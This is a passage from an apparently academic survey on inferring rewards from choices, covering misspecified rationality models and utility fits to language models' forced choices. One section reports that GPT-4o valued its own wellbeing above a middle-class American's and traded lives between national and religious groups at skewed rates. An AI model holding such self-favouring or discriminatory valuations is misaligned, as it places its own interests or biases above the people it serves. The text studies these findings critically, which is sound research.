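2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ′ − γ| / [(1 − γ′) × (1 − γ)]

With five actions, a largest reward of 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the formula gives 500. A divergence that large would mean the model assigned almost no probability to the agent's actual choices, so the formula provides no useful guarantee here, and the experiments are better evidence.

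Hong and colleagues simulated an agent on an 8-by-4 grid that could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or take a longer, more dangerous route to a goal worth 3. Each move had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. The observer assumed a softmax agent with correct beliefs and inferred the goal's value from 64 candidates between 1 and 4. Some agents underestimated the chance of slipping, which made them favour the goal, and others were short-sighted, which made them favour the waypoint. In all three grids they tried, a small divergence went with a small error in the inferred value, and the error grew less than proportionally as the divergence rose.

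They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's horizontal position from 10,000 observations of agents that misjudged their engines' power or had not finished learning to play.

Ten people then played a simplified version. They generally failed to allow for gravity, and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate these players and treated it as the true agent. They gave the observer a series of models mixing this policy with near-optimal play. The error in the inferred position shrank as the model's share of human behaviour grew.

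Some of this improvement was inevitable, because the series ended with an exact model of the agent. The more informative finding is that the error fell before the model was almost perfect. But each experiment inferred only one number, so there was little room for the ambiguities that arise when a reward can take any value in any state.

### Assuming the wrong precision

Observers often set the precision without evidence. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, note that earlier work usually fixes it at 1 or at some other default for every kind of feedback. They conclude that an observer who cannot estimate the precision should assume a low value.

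Three results support this advice. If the agent never makes mistakes, the true reward is among the best-fitting rewards at any finite precision the observer assumes, even a low one. Assuming a higher precision makes the observer more confident in whatever she infers. And if the agent makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed precision rises.

For example, a travel adviser knows that his client values one of two trips, to the beach or to the city, at 1 and the other at 0, but he does not know which. She prefers the beach, and he watches her choose between them five times. If her precision is 1, there is about a one in eight chance that she will choose the city at least three times. If she chooses the city three times and the beach twice, an adviser who assumes a precision of 1 puts the odds that she prefers the city at 2.7 to 1, while one who assumes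 a precision of 5 puts them at 148 to 1.

Suppose he can also book a mixed trip that has the same value to her whichever one she prefers, and he books whatever has the highest expected utility. On average, she loses the following amounts compared with a beach trip:

| Assumed precision | Loss if the mixed trip is worth 0.95 | Loss if the mixed trip is worth 0.80 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
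| 1 (correct) | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

At a precision of 0.2, the adviser never becomes confident enough to book anything but the mixed trip. This does little harm if the mixed trip is nearly as good as the beach, and overestimating the precision is then much worse. If the mixed trip is a poor compromise, underestimating does more harm. Ghosal and colleagues' advice is therefore sound where hedging does little harm, but their three results do not show that it holds in general.

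They propose measuring the precision instead. In simulations on small grids, they assigned an agent four known reward functions, collected five pieces of feedback on each, and fitted the precision to that feedback. They then inferred an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback, choosing among 1,000 candidates. For very noisy agents, the fitted precision gave much better results than a default of 1, and almost as good as the true value.

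Fitting the precision can also compensate for some systematic biases, because a biased agent looks somewhat like a noisy one. It helped with short-sighted agents and with agents that judged an experience by its most intense moments, but not with optimistic agents, which overestimate the chance of good outcomes. The fitted precision for optimistic agents varied from one reward to another, so a value measured on known rewards did not carry over to an unknown one. When agents were extremely optimistic, no candidate reward reproduced their behaviour well.

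Even a good fit did not guarantee that the inferred reward was correct. When the agents were extremely short-sighted, with a discount factor of 0.1, the fitted precision was stable and the softmax rule matched their behaviour almost exactly. But many candidate rewards explained that behaviour about equally well, and an observer who knew the agents' actual bias inferred the reward more accurately. Checking only how well a choice model predicts behaviour would not reveal this problem.

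Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned rewards. Slippery controls made the demonstrations difficult. For each reward, the observer estimated the precision from feedback on the other four. This improved inference from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when a program chose which kind of feedback to request. A program that overestimates the precision of clumsy demonstrations will keep requesting them when comparisons would be more informative. Seven people are too few to estimate the size of these benefits, and all of them pursued assigned goals.

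### Harmless and harmful mistakes

Skalse and Abate are stricter about what counts as a small error. Their distance between two rewards is 0 when both rank all policies the same way and 1 when one ranking is the reverse of the other. Hong and colleagues instead measure the distance between reward parameters. By that measure, doubling every reward can be a large error, although it doesn't change which policies are better. A tiny reward and its negative are close together, although they rank all policies in opposite orders.

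With this distance, they prove that a wrong softmax model is harmless under one condition, which is that the agent behaves exactly as the model predicts for a reward close to its true one. A wrong precision meets this condition because it only rescales the inferred reward. The adviser's example is consistent with this result, because he knew that the trips were worth 0 and 1 and so could not compensate for the wrong precision by rescaling them. He also saw only five choices.

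Other mistakes can do unlimited harm by this standard. Suppose an agent would choose A over B 50.1% of the time, but a slight bias lowers this to 49.9%. The inferred utility gap changes from 0.004 to −0.004, which reverses the ranking. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous model of behaviour can guarantee even a modest degree of accuracy against deviations like this, however small they are. Requiring rewards to have a fixed overall size does not help, because almost all of that size could come from potential shaping, while the part that affects the agent's choices could still be tiny.

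Reversing the ranking does little damage if the agent barely cares which option it gets, but could do serious damage if the agent cares a lot and chooses carelessly. The distance treats both cases as complete reversals because it ignores the size of the reward.

Skalse and Abate also prove that any error in the assumed discount factor, however small, can put the inferred reward at least 0.5 away from the true one, as long as the agent's actions affect which state comes next. This is a large error, since unrelated rewards are about 0.7 apart. In the example with two states and two buttons, suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 is indifferent between the buttons, and the observer assumes 0.89. Potential shaping with potentials of 0 and 1,000 then gives her a reward that fits the agent's behaviour perfectly. At the true discount factor, this reward is equivalent to a penalty of 10 for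 every step that ends in state 2, so an assistant that pursued it would do almost anything to avoid that state.

The effect of a mistaken discount factor depends heavily on which rewards the observer considers possible, as the example of the traveller buying plane tickets shows. Suppose the observer knows that paying for the ticket costs the traveller 7 and that only the holiday rewards her. Log-odds of 2 in favour of buying then imply that the holiday is worth 9 divided by the discount factor. The true discount factor of 0.9 gives a value of 10, and a mistaken 0.89 gives 10.1. With only one unknown, a small mistake in the discount factor causes only a small error in the inferred reward, as in Hong and colleagues' experiments. The extreme results occur only when rewards are so large that a difference of 0.01 in the discount factor produces a penalty of 10. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting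 the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, but point out that the observer must then be sure that the restricted set includes the true reward.

They prove a similar theorem for an observer who is wrong about what the agent's actions lead to. In the earlier example, the button's large rewards cancelled out when it failed 1% of the time. An observer who believed it failed 2% of the time could infer a completely wrong reward. They also cite Freedman and colleagues (2020), who found that being wrong about which options were available to the agent can be catastrophic.

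### Rational, perverse or merely habitual

All these results measure error relative to a known true reward and a known way of deciding, but an observer of a real person knows neither. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone cannot separate the reward from the *planner*, the procedure that turns a reward into behaviour.

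Suppose a traveller chooses Cardiff over Bangkok 73% of the time. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Utility of Cardiff minus Bangkok | How she chooses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rational | 1 | Softmax rule with precision 1 |
| Anti-rational | −1 | Softmax rule with precision −1, which favours worse options |
| Habitual | 0 | Habit of choosing Cardiff 73% of the time |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. The proof is trivial, because one such planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. Watching the agent in more environments helped with potential shaping but doesn't help here, because a planner can specify what the agent does in every environment.

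The deadline method for separating habit from utility has the same problem. Longer deliberation moved an agent's choices towards option b. If every utility and every precision changed sign, the model would fit those choices equally well, but b would be the worst option. The method ranks b first only because the observer assumes that deliberation brings an agent closer to what it wants.

Without any assumption about the planner, an assistant cannot limit the harm it might do. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017) to show that, whatever the assistant does, some reward compatible with the person's behaviour would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

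### Does simplicity settle the question?

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists routinely do, does not work for inferring an agent's goals from its choices when how it decides is unknown. They measure a theory's simplicity by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it.

Take any planner and reward that together produce a person's behaviour. A few extra instructions, which apply the planner to the reward, turn a program for this pair into a program for the behaviour. A few more instructions turn the behaviour into one of three *degenerate* pairs:

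- a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the observed behaviour, with a reward of zero
- a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does
- a planner that takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does

Each of these is therefore almost as simple as the simplest planner-reward pair. By a similar argument, reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward adds only a few instructions, so a sensible explanation of a person is about as simple as its opposite.

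Whether a program takes only "a few instructions" depends on the programming language. A contrived language could express the correct explanation as a single symbol and make every other program extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by assuming a "reasonable" one, in which the necessary operations are short. They acknowledge that "reasonable" has no settled definition here.

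Small differences in length can also greatly change an explanation's prior probability. If each extra bit halves that probability, an explanation 20 bits longer is about a million times less probable. Degenerate pairs can therefore be almost as simple as the simplest pair but much less probable. To conclude that favoring simplicity misleads the observer, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the sensible explanation to be clearly more complex than the degenerate ones.

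They call this a conjecture and do not prove it. They argue mainly that a sensible explanation has to specify people's biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that people disagree with one another, and sometimes with their earlier selves, about what is rational, and that centuries of study have not produced a simple way to derive someone's goals from their behaviour.

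In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), one referee called this assumption strong and unjustified, but found the explanation given in response convincing and raised the paper's score. The same referee thought the theorem about worst-case loss added little to Everitt and colleagues' work. Another referee complained that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without evidence from any human task.

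Another objection is that the complexity of human bias does not give degenerate pairs an advantage in simplicity, because they must reproduce the same behaviour, including the effect of social security numbers on the price people will pay for chocolate. Perhaps the shortest program that does so represents what the person wants and then plans for it imperfectly. In that case the sensible explanation needs almost no extra code, and a degenerate pair is the same program plus some unnecessary instructions.

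The best answer to this objection is that a sensible explanation also has to classify parts of the behaviour, with paying more because of an irrelevant number classed as a mistake and paying more for better chocolate as a preference. A program could reproduce both behaviours without distinguishing them. Whether the shortest program would distinguish them depends on how minds work, and neither side has evidence about that.

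The argument seems much stronger for the reversed pair, because a program that minimises a stored number can be as short as one that maximises it. The observer therefore cannot tell from the program's length whether the number is a cost the agent sensibly avoids or a reward it perversely avoids.

Penalising programs for running slowly, as well as for being long, does not obviously help either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the planner that ignores rewards takes about as long to run as the behaviour itself, so it remains among the best explanations. The other two degenerate pairs also remain among the best if planners can read the code that computes the reward.

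Two explanations of a person can predict identical behaviour and still have very different consequences for an AI system that tries to give the person what she wants. In physics, one can also invent theories that fit every observation, but this doesn't cause the same problem. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a short follow-up to the paper, gives the example of invisible angels that push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. A physicist could use the angel theory for predictions without harm.

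The discussion of that post uses the example of a coffee drinker to illustrate the danger. An AI system might infer that she would rather drink less coffee but can't wake up without it. By similar reasoning, it might infer that she really wants heroin and is making a mistake by not trying it, since she would probably want more once she had tried it.

### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

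Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what counts as a goal and what counts as a mistake, and that behaviour alone cannot establish them. The softmax rule with a positive precision includes one such assumption, that the agent tends to choose what is better for it. People must share many of these assumptions, because they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

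Knowing how an agent works internally could help identify its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one possible hand of Bob's could beat hers, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls. Two exactly opposite rewards could explain her call. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have concluded from his confidence that she will.

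An observer who could read Alice's decision procedure might find that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half. That would suggest that Alice wants money. A procedure that estimated the chance from Bob's behaviour and called when it was below one half would suggest that she wants to lose it. But the observer has to know that a quantity inside the procedure represents the chance of winning, and she can't rely on labels to tell her, because a program's labels may be misleading and a brain has none.

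Another approach is to learn the planner from tasks where the observer already knows the goal. If an experimenter pays people for points and they collect points, they are not anti-rational in that task. She can record their typical mistakes and allow for them when she infers goals she doesn't know. This assumes both that people adopt the goal they are given and that they make the same kinds of mistakes when pursuing their own goals. Ghosal and colleagues' calibration is a simple version in which the planner has one adjustable number. Their optimistic agents show how the second assumption can fail.

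Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried a much more flexible version. They trained a *differentiable planner*, a planning algorithm that a computer can adjust gradually to fit data, to imitate how a demonstrator plans. Learning the planner sometimes led to better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But a differentiable planner only approximates exact planning, and the loss from this approximation was much larger than the benefit of learning the planner. They recommend combining flexible learning with what researchers already know about human biases. A more accurate planner than those available in 2019 might change the balance.

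An observer who knows an agent's biases can even learn more from its choices than from those of a rational agent. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give an example in which two rewards of different sizes lie near a dangerous hole. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so its choice reveals nothing about which one it prefers. An optimistic agent heads for the larger reward despite the danger. An observer who knows that the agent is optimistic learns which reward it prefers, but one who assumes that it is rational may conclude that it does not mind falling into the hole.

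## Utility models fitted to the choices of language models

A language model can answer the same question thousands of times without remembering its earlier answers, so an observer can measure its choice frequencies much more accurately than a person's. Researchers have used such data to investigate whether a utility model fits the choices, whether precision differs between conditions, and whether the fitted utilities are goals the language model would act on. The evidence for a good fit is strong. The only clear differences in precision come from one language model released in 2024, and the evidence that the utilities are goals is weak.

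### From forced choices to utilities

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues fitted utilities to the choices of 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. They showed a model two of these at a time as options A and B, asked which state it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair 20 times, 10 in each order.

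They then fitted a *Thurstonian* model, a random utility model with normal noise. Each outcome x has its own average utility μ(x) and its own variance σ²(x):

P(x over y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)])

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Because the variances can differ, the same gap in average utility can produce different choice frequencies. If x's average utility is 1 higher than y's and both have a standard deviation of 0.5, the language model chooses x 92% of the time. If y's standard deviation is 2 instead, it chooses x only 69% of the time. Whatever the variances, the language model chooses the outcome with the higher average utility more than half the time, so the Thurstonian model, like Bradley–Terry, cannot represent a cycle.

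The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs. Mazeika and colleagues compared 8,965 of them, about 7%, which required about 179,000 answers from each language model. They started with random pairs and refitted the utilities after each batch. For the next batch, they favoured pairs whose outcomes had similar fitted utilities and had appeared in few comparisons. Close pairs are useful because a model tends to choose the same outcome every time when the utilities are far apart, which gives little information about the size of the gap.

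Mazeika and colleagues tested the fit on random pairs of outcomes that they had left out of it, predicting which outcome the language model would choose more often. The predictions were right for 92.0% of pairs with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and for 50.3% with a simulated respondent that answered by flipping a coin.

The fit was also better for more capable language models. Its accuracy correlated at 0.76 with their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Cycles became rarer too, and Mazeika and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of random triples of outcomes formed a cycle for the largest models, although their figure for GPT-4o works out to about 2.5%. They conclude that coherent values emerge as models grow. Part of the trend may have a simpler cause, since a small model that struggles to follow lettered questions will both do badly on MMLU and give inconsistent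 answers.

The good fit has held up in newer language models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven of them, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. For each one, they fitted separate utilities for outcomes involving religions, animal species, countries and government policies. The 28 fits predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and the worst predicted 88.9%. Other researchers have applied the method to narrower subjects. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) tests all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios about education, 10 times each, so its fit does not depend on which pairs an algorithm selects.

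These accuracy figures are much better evidence for the ranking of outcomes than for the distances between them. A prediction counts as correct even if the fitted model gives GPT-4o a 55% chance of choosing an outcome that it chooses 99% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues' lottery experiment is better evidence about distances. They compared the fitted utility of a lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, with the average utility of its prizes. The gap between the two tended to shrink as MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −0.87. More capable language models therefore behave more like agents with cardinal utilities.

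### How the exchange rates work

The most striking results concern how many lives in one group a language model treats as equal to one life in another. Mazeika and colleagues estimated the utility of various quantities of each good, such as saving different numbers of people from a given country, and fitted a curve to them:

utility of N units = a × log N + b

Two quantities are equivalent if they have the same utility. When two goods have the same slope a, the exchange rate between them is exp((difference in b) / a). The choice of unit for utility doesn't affect this rate, because changing the unit multiplies a and b by the same number.

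On this measure, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as 10 American lives, and one atheist's life about as much as 10 Christian lives. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

Because the exchange rate is exponential in the difference in utility, a small difference can produce a large rate. A difference of 1.15 in b gives a rate of 10 to 1 when the slope is 0.5, and 100 to 1 when the slope is 0.25. A language model whose choices depend weakly on the number of lives can therefore show an extreme exchange rate even if it only mildly favours one group.

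If the slopes differ, the exchange rate depends on the quantity. Suppose N units of one good have a utility of 0.5 × log N, and N units of another have a utility of 0.4 × log N + 0.5. Then 10 units of the second good are worth 17 of the first, but 1,000 units are worth only 683.

Mazeika and colleagues report that the curves usually fit very well, and they excluded any good whose curve had a mean squared error above 0.05. A good just below this limit has a typical error of 0.22 in each fitted utility. At a slope of 0.5, that error changes the exchange rate by a factor of about 1.6, although averaging over many quantities reduces it. An observer could also check a rate directly by offering the model a choice between 10 American lives and one Japanese life and seeing whether its choices split evenly.

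### Position bias and indifference

One objection is that a forced choice can make an indifferent agent look as if it has a preference. Language models often choose by position. On pairs where neither outcome clearly won, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", regardless of the order of the outcomes.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that when a language model has to pick a letter and picks the same one whichever order the two options appear in, it is expressing indifference. When they offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. When they raised the amount to $10,000, it took the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it took the car. Averaging the two orders turns "always A" into an even split. Across many language models, this averaging also made the fitted utilities better at predicting held-out choices.

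The averaging answers the objection about position, since an agent that always answers "A" ends up with no apparent preference. But that agent may not be indifferent, because a strong position bias can hide a preference. Suppose GPT-4o follows the logistic model, prefers the car by 1, and adds 4 to the utility of whichever option is labelled A. It would choose the car 99% of the time when the car comes first and 5% when it comes second, for an average of 52%. Without the bias, it would choose the car 73% of the time.

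Averaging can therefore make a weak preference look like indifference. The improvement in accuracy does not show which explanation is right, because averaging would also improve accuracy if position were simply a bias. An observer could estimate position bias as a separate term in the model, as Frauen and colleagues did for comparisons of language models' answers.

Averaging over both orders of the options also doesn't correct for other ways a language model might break ties. If a model were indifferent between two outcomes but always picked the one with the more familiar wording, it would pick the same outcome in both orders and so appear to prefer it.

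### What the question means

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities depend on how the questions were presented. They translated the questions into six other languages, changed the punctuation and spelling, rephrased the question, replaced "A" and "B" with other labels, and placed the questions after long software engineering tasks. For both GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, the utilities from different versions were highly correlated.

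This is good evidence for a stable ranking, but exchange rates can change a lot while the correlation stays high. Suppose the utilities have a standard deviation of 1, and a new wording shifts the utility of each good by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2. The correlation between the old and new utilities would be about 0.98, but with a slope of 0.5, a typical exchange rate would change by a factor of about 1.8.

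A deeper objection is that the original question is ambiguous. It describes the options as observations about the state of the world, so a language model might judge which piece of news is better instead of deciding whom to save. News that someone has recovered from a terminal illness also implies that the person was ill, and the question leaves open whether the people in the other option will die. When critics reran part of the experiment with wording that specified who would live and who would die under each option, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini showed much weaker preferences between religions and between nationalities.

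One defence of the original wording is that people die of terminal illness in every country, so the news reveals little else about the world. Another is that the longer wording describes different states of the world, which could reasonably have different utilities. But someone who reads that GPT-4o would trade 10 American lives for one Japanese life will take this as a claim about whom it would save. If the rate changes when the question specifies that, the original rate is poor evidence for the claim. The exchange rates also reportedly move much closer to 1 when the language models reason before answering.

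Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation: their questions do not specify the starting state of the world. A language model that believes cancer has already been cured may assign little utility to news of a cure. Two language models could therefore want the same things and still have different fitted utilities.

The utilities also depend on the persona in the prompt. When Mazeika and colleagues told a language model to answer as various American politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. A fitted utility function therefore describes a language model under a particular prompt.

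### Does precision fall with temperature?

A language model picks each word, or part of a word, by the softmax rule, with the network's scores in place of utilities. Its *sampling temperature*, which developers can change, is the reciprocal of the precision. If the model answers a two-option question with a single letter and its scores stay the same, doubling the temperature halves the log-odds of one answer over the other.

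The effect on a longer decision is harder to predict. Helzner tested it with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two tasks: choosing which insurance claim to send to investigators, and choosing between gambles on urns, some with uncertain contents. Each choice offered two to four options from a pool of 30. The model first wrote an assessment of each claim or gamble, then used these assessments to choose.

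Helzner used five temperatures for each combination of language model and task, from 0 to 1.5 for GPT-4o and from 0 to 1 for Claude, whose maximum is 1. At each temperature he collected about 300 choices, by presenting about 100 problems in three different orders. He then fitted a softmax model in which expected utility takes the place of utility, with utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how much the fitted precision changed per unit of temperature, with 90% credible intervals:

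| | Insurance claims | Urn gambles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | −24.6 (−52.4 to −6.7) | −38.4 (−72.1 to −10.0) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −2.9 (−42.9 to 30.8) | −15.0 (−52.2 to 19.6) |

GPT-4o's precision fell as temperature rose on both tasks. On the gambles, it dropped from 110 at temperature 0 to 52 at temperature 1.5. These numbers look large because the options' expected utilities are close together. Under Helzner's prior assumptions, the best and worst gambles on a menu typically differ by only about 0.1 in expected utility.

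Claude's results are inconclusive. Helzner calculates that the experiment on insurance claims could reliably detect only a slope of about −36 or steeper, which would roughly halve Claude's average precision over its range of temperatures. The experiment would probably have missed a slope as steep as GPT-4o's, so the results do not show that temperature affects the two language models differently. Helzner puts the probability that GPT-4o's slope is steeper on the insurance task at 0.82.

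The experiment supports the claim that GPT-4o's precision differs between temperatures, but does not explain why. A higher temperature could make the assessments worse, make the final choice more random, or both.

The fitted precision is also hard to interpret at temperature 0. At that setting a language model gives nearly the same answer each time it receives the same prompt, but GPT-4o's fitted precision was 110, not infinite. This is partly because Helzner's prior favours moderate values. The softmax noise also absorbs choices that consistently follow some rule other than expected utility, much as the fitted precision partly absorbed the biases of Ghosal and colleagues' simulated agents.

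Mazeika and colleagues also varied the temperature and found that GPT-4o's fitted utilities hardly changed, with correlations above 0.99. This is consistent with Helzner's result, because a correlation does not depend on the unit of utility and so is unaffected by a uniform change in precision.

Helzner's experiment provides little evidence about either language model's goals. The choices recorded in it constrain the estimates of precision much more tightly than the estimates of utility, and they do not identify the language models' beliefs about the options. For instance, the fitted model cannot distinguish aversion to uncertain odds from pessimism about them. It is also unknown whether precision falls with temperature in language models released since 2024.

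### Do the utilities predict behaviour?

If the fitted utilities are an agent's goals, the agent should also act on them outside the questions used to fit them. Mazeika and colleagues tested this by asking language models open-ended questions, such as which painting from a museum they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time, and smaller ones did so less often. This shows some consistency between the two kinds of question, but both ask for a stated preference about a hypothetical situation.

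Their attempt to change a language model's utilities also suggests that its forced choices and its answers to open-ended questions can diverge. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta, to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly on new forced choices rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, but the share of its open-ended answers that matched its highest-utility option fell from 36.6% to 30.0%.

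In a more demanding test, Zhou and Ackerman asked their seven language models to write essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and to translate from Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the language model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that language model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. A panel of three other language models then compared the two pieces of writing without seeing the promised outcomes.

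If the utilities worked as incentives, the more valued outcomes should have produced better writing. Zhou and Ackerman made 8,400 such comparisons, and used the same procedure to test three other changes to the prompt:

| Comparison | First version wins | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-utility outcome against low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to make an effort against no instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
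| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Promising high-utility outcomes made no detectable difference to the quality of the writing, either overall or in any of the 28 combinations of language model and task. Instructing the models to make an effort improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models could write better and the judges could detect the improvement. The promised outcome could also affect the writing, since outcomes involving harmful causes made it worse. However, those causes were chosen without reference to the fitted utilities, and developers had probably trained the models to avoid them.

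Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent preferences in forced choices are not evidence that those preferences motivate a language model elsewhere. Their experiment supports this for writing quality, where the interval allows only a small average effect, but the preferences could still influence other behaviour. A translator who cares deeply about a charity may translate no better when a client promises to donate to it, because she already does her best for every client. Developers similarly train language models to be helpful to every user.

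Other behaviour follows the fitted preferences more closely. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, which found that language models' preferences matched the donation advice they gave and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Donation advice is much more like the original questions than translation is, because both require the language model to compare outcomes.
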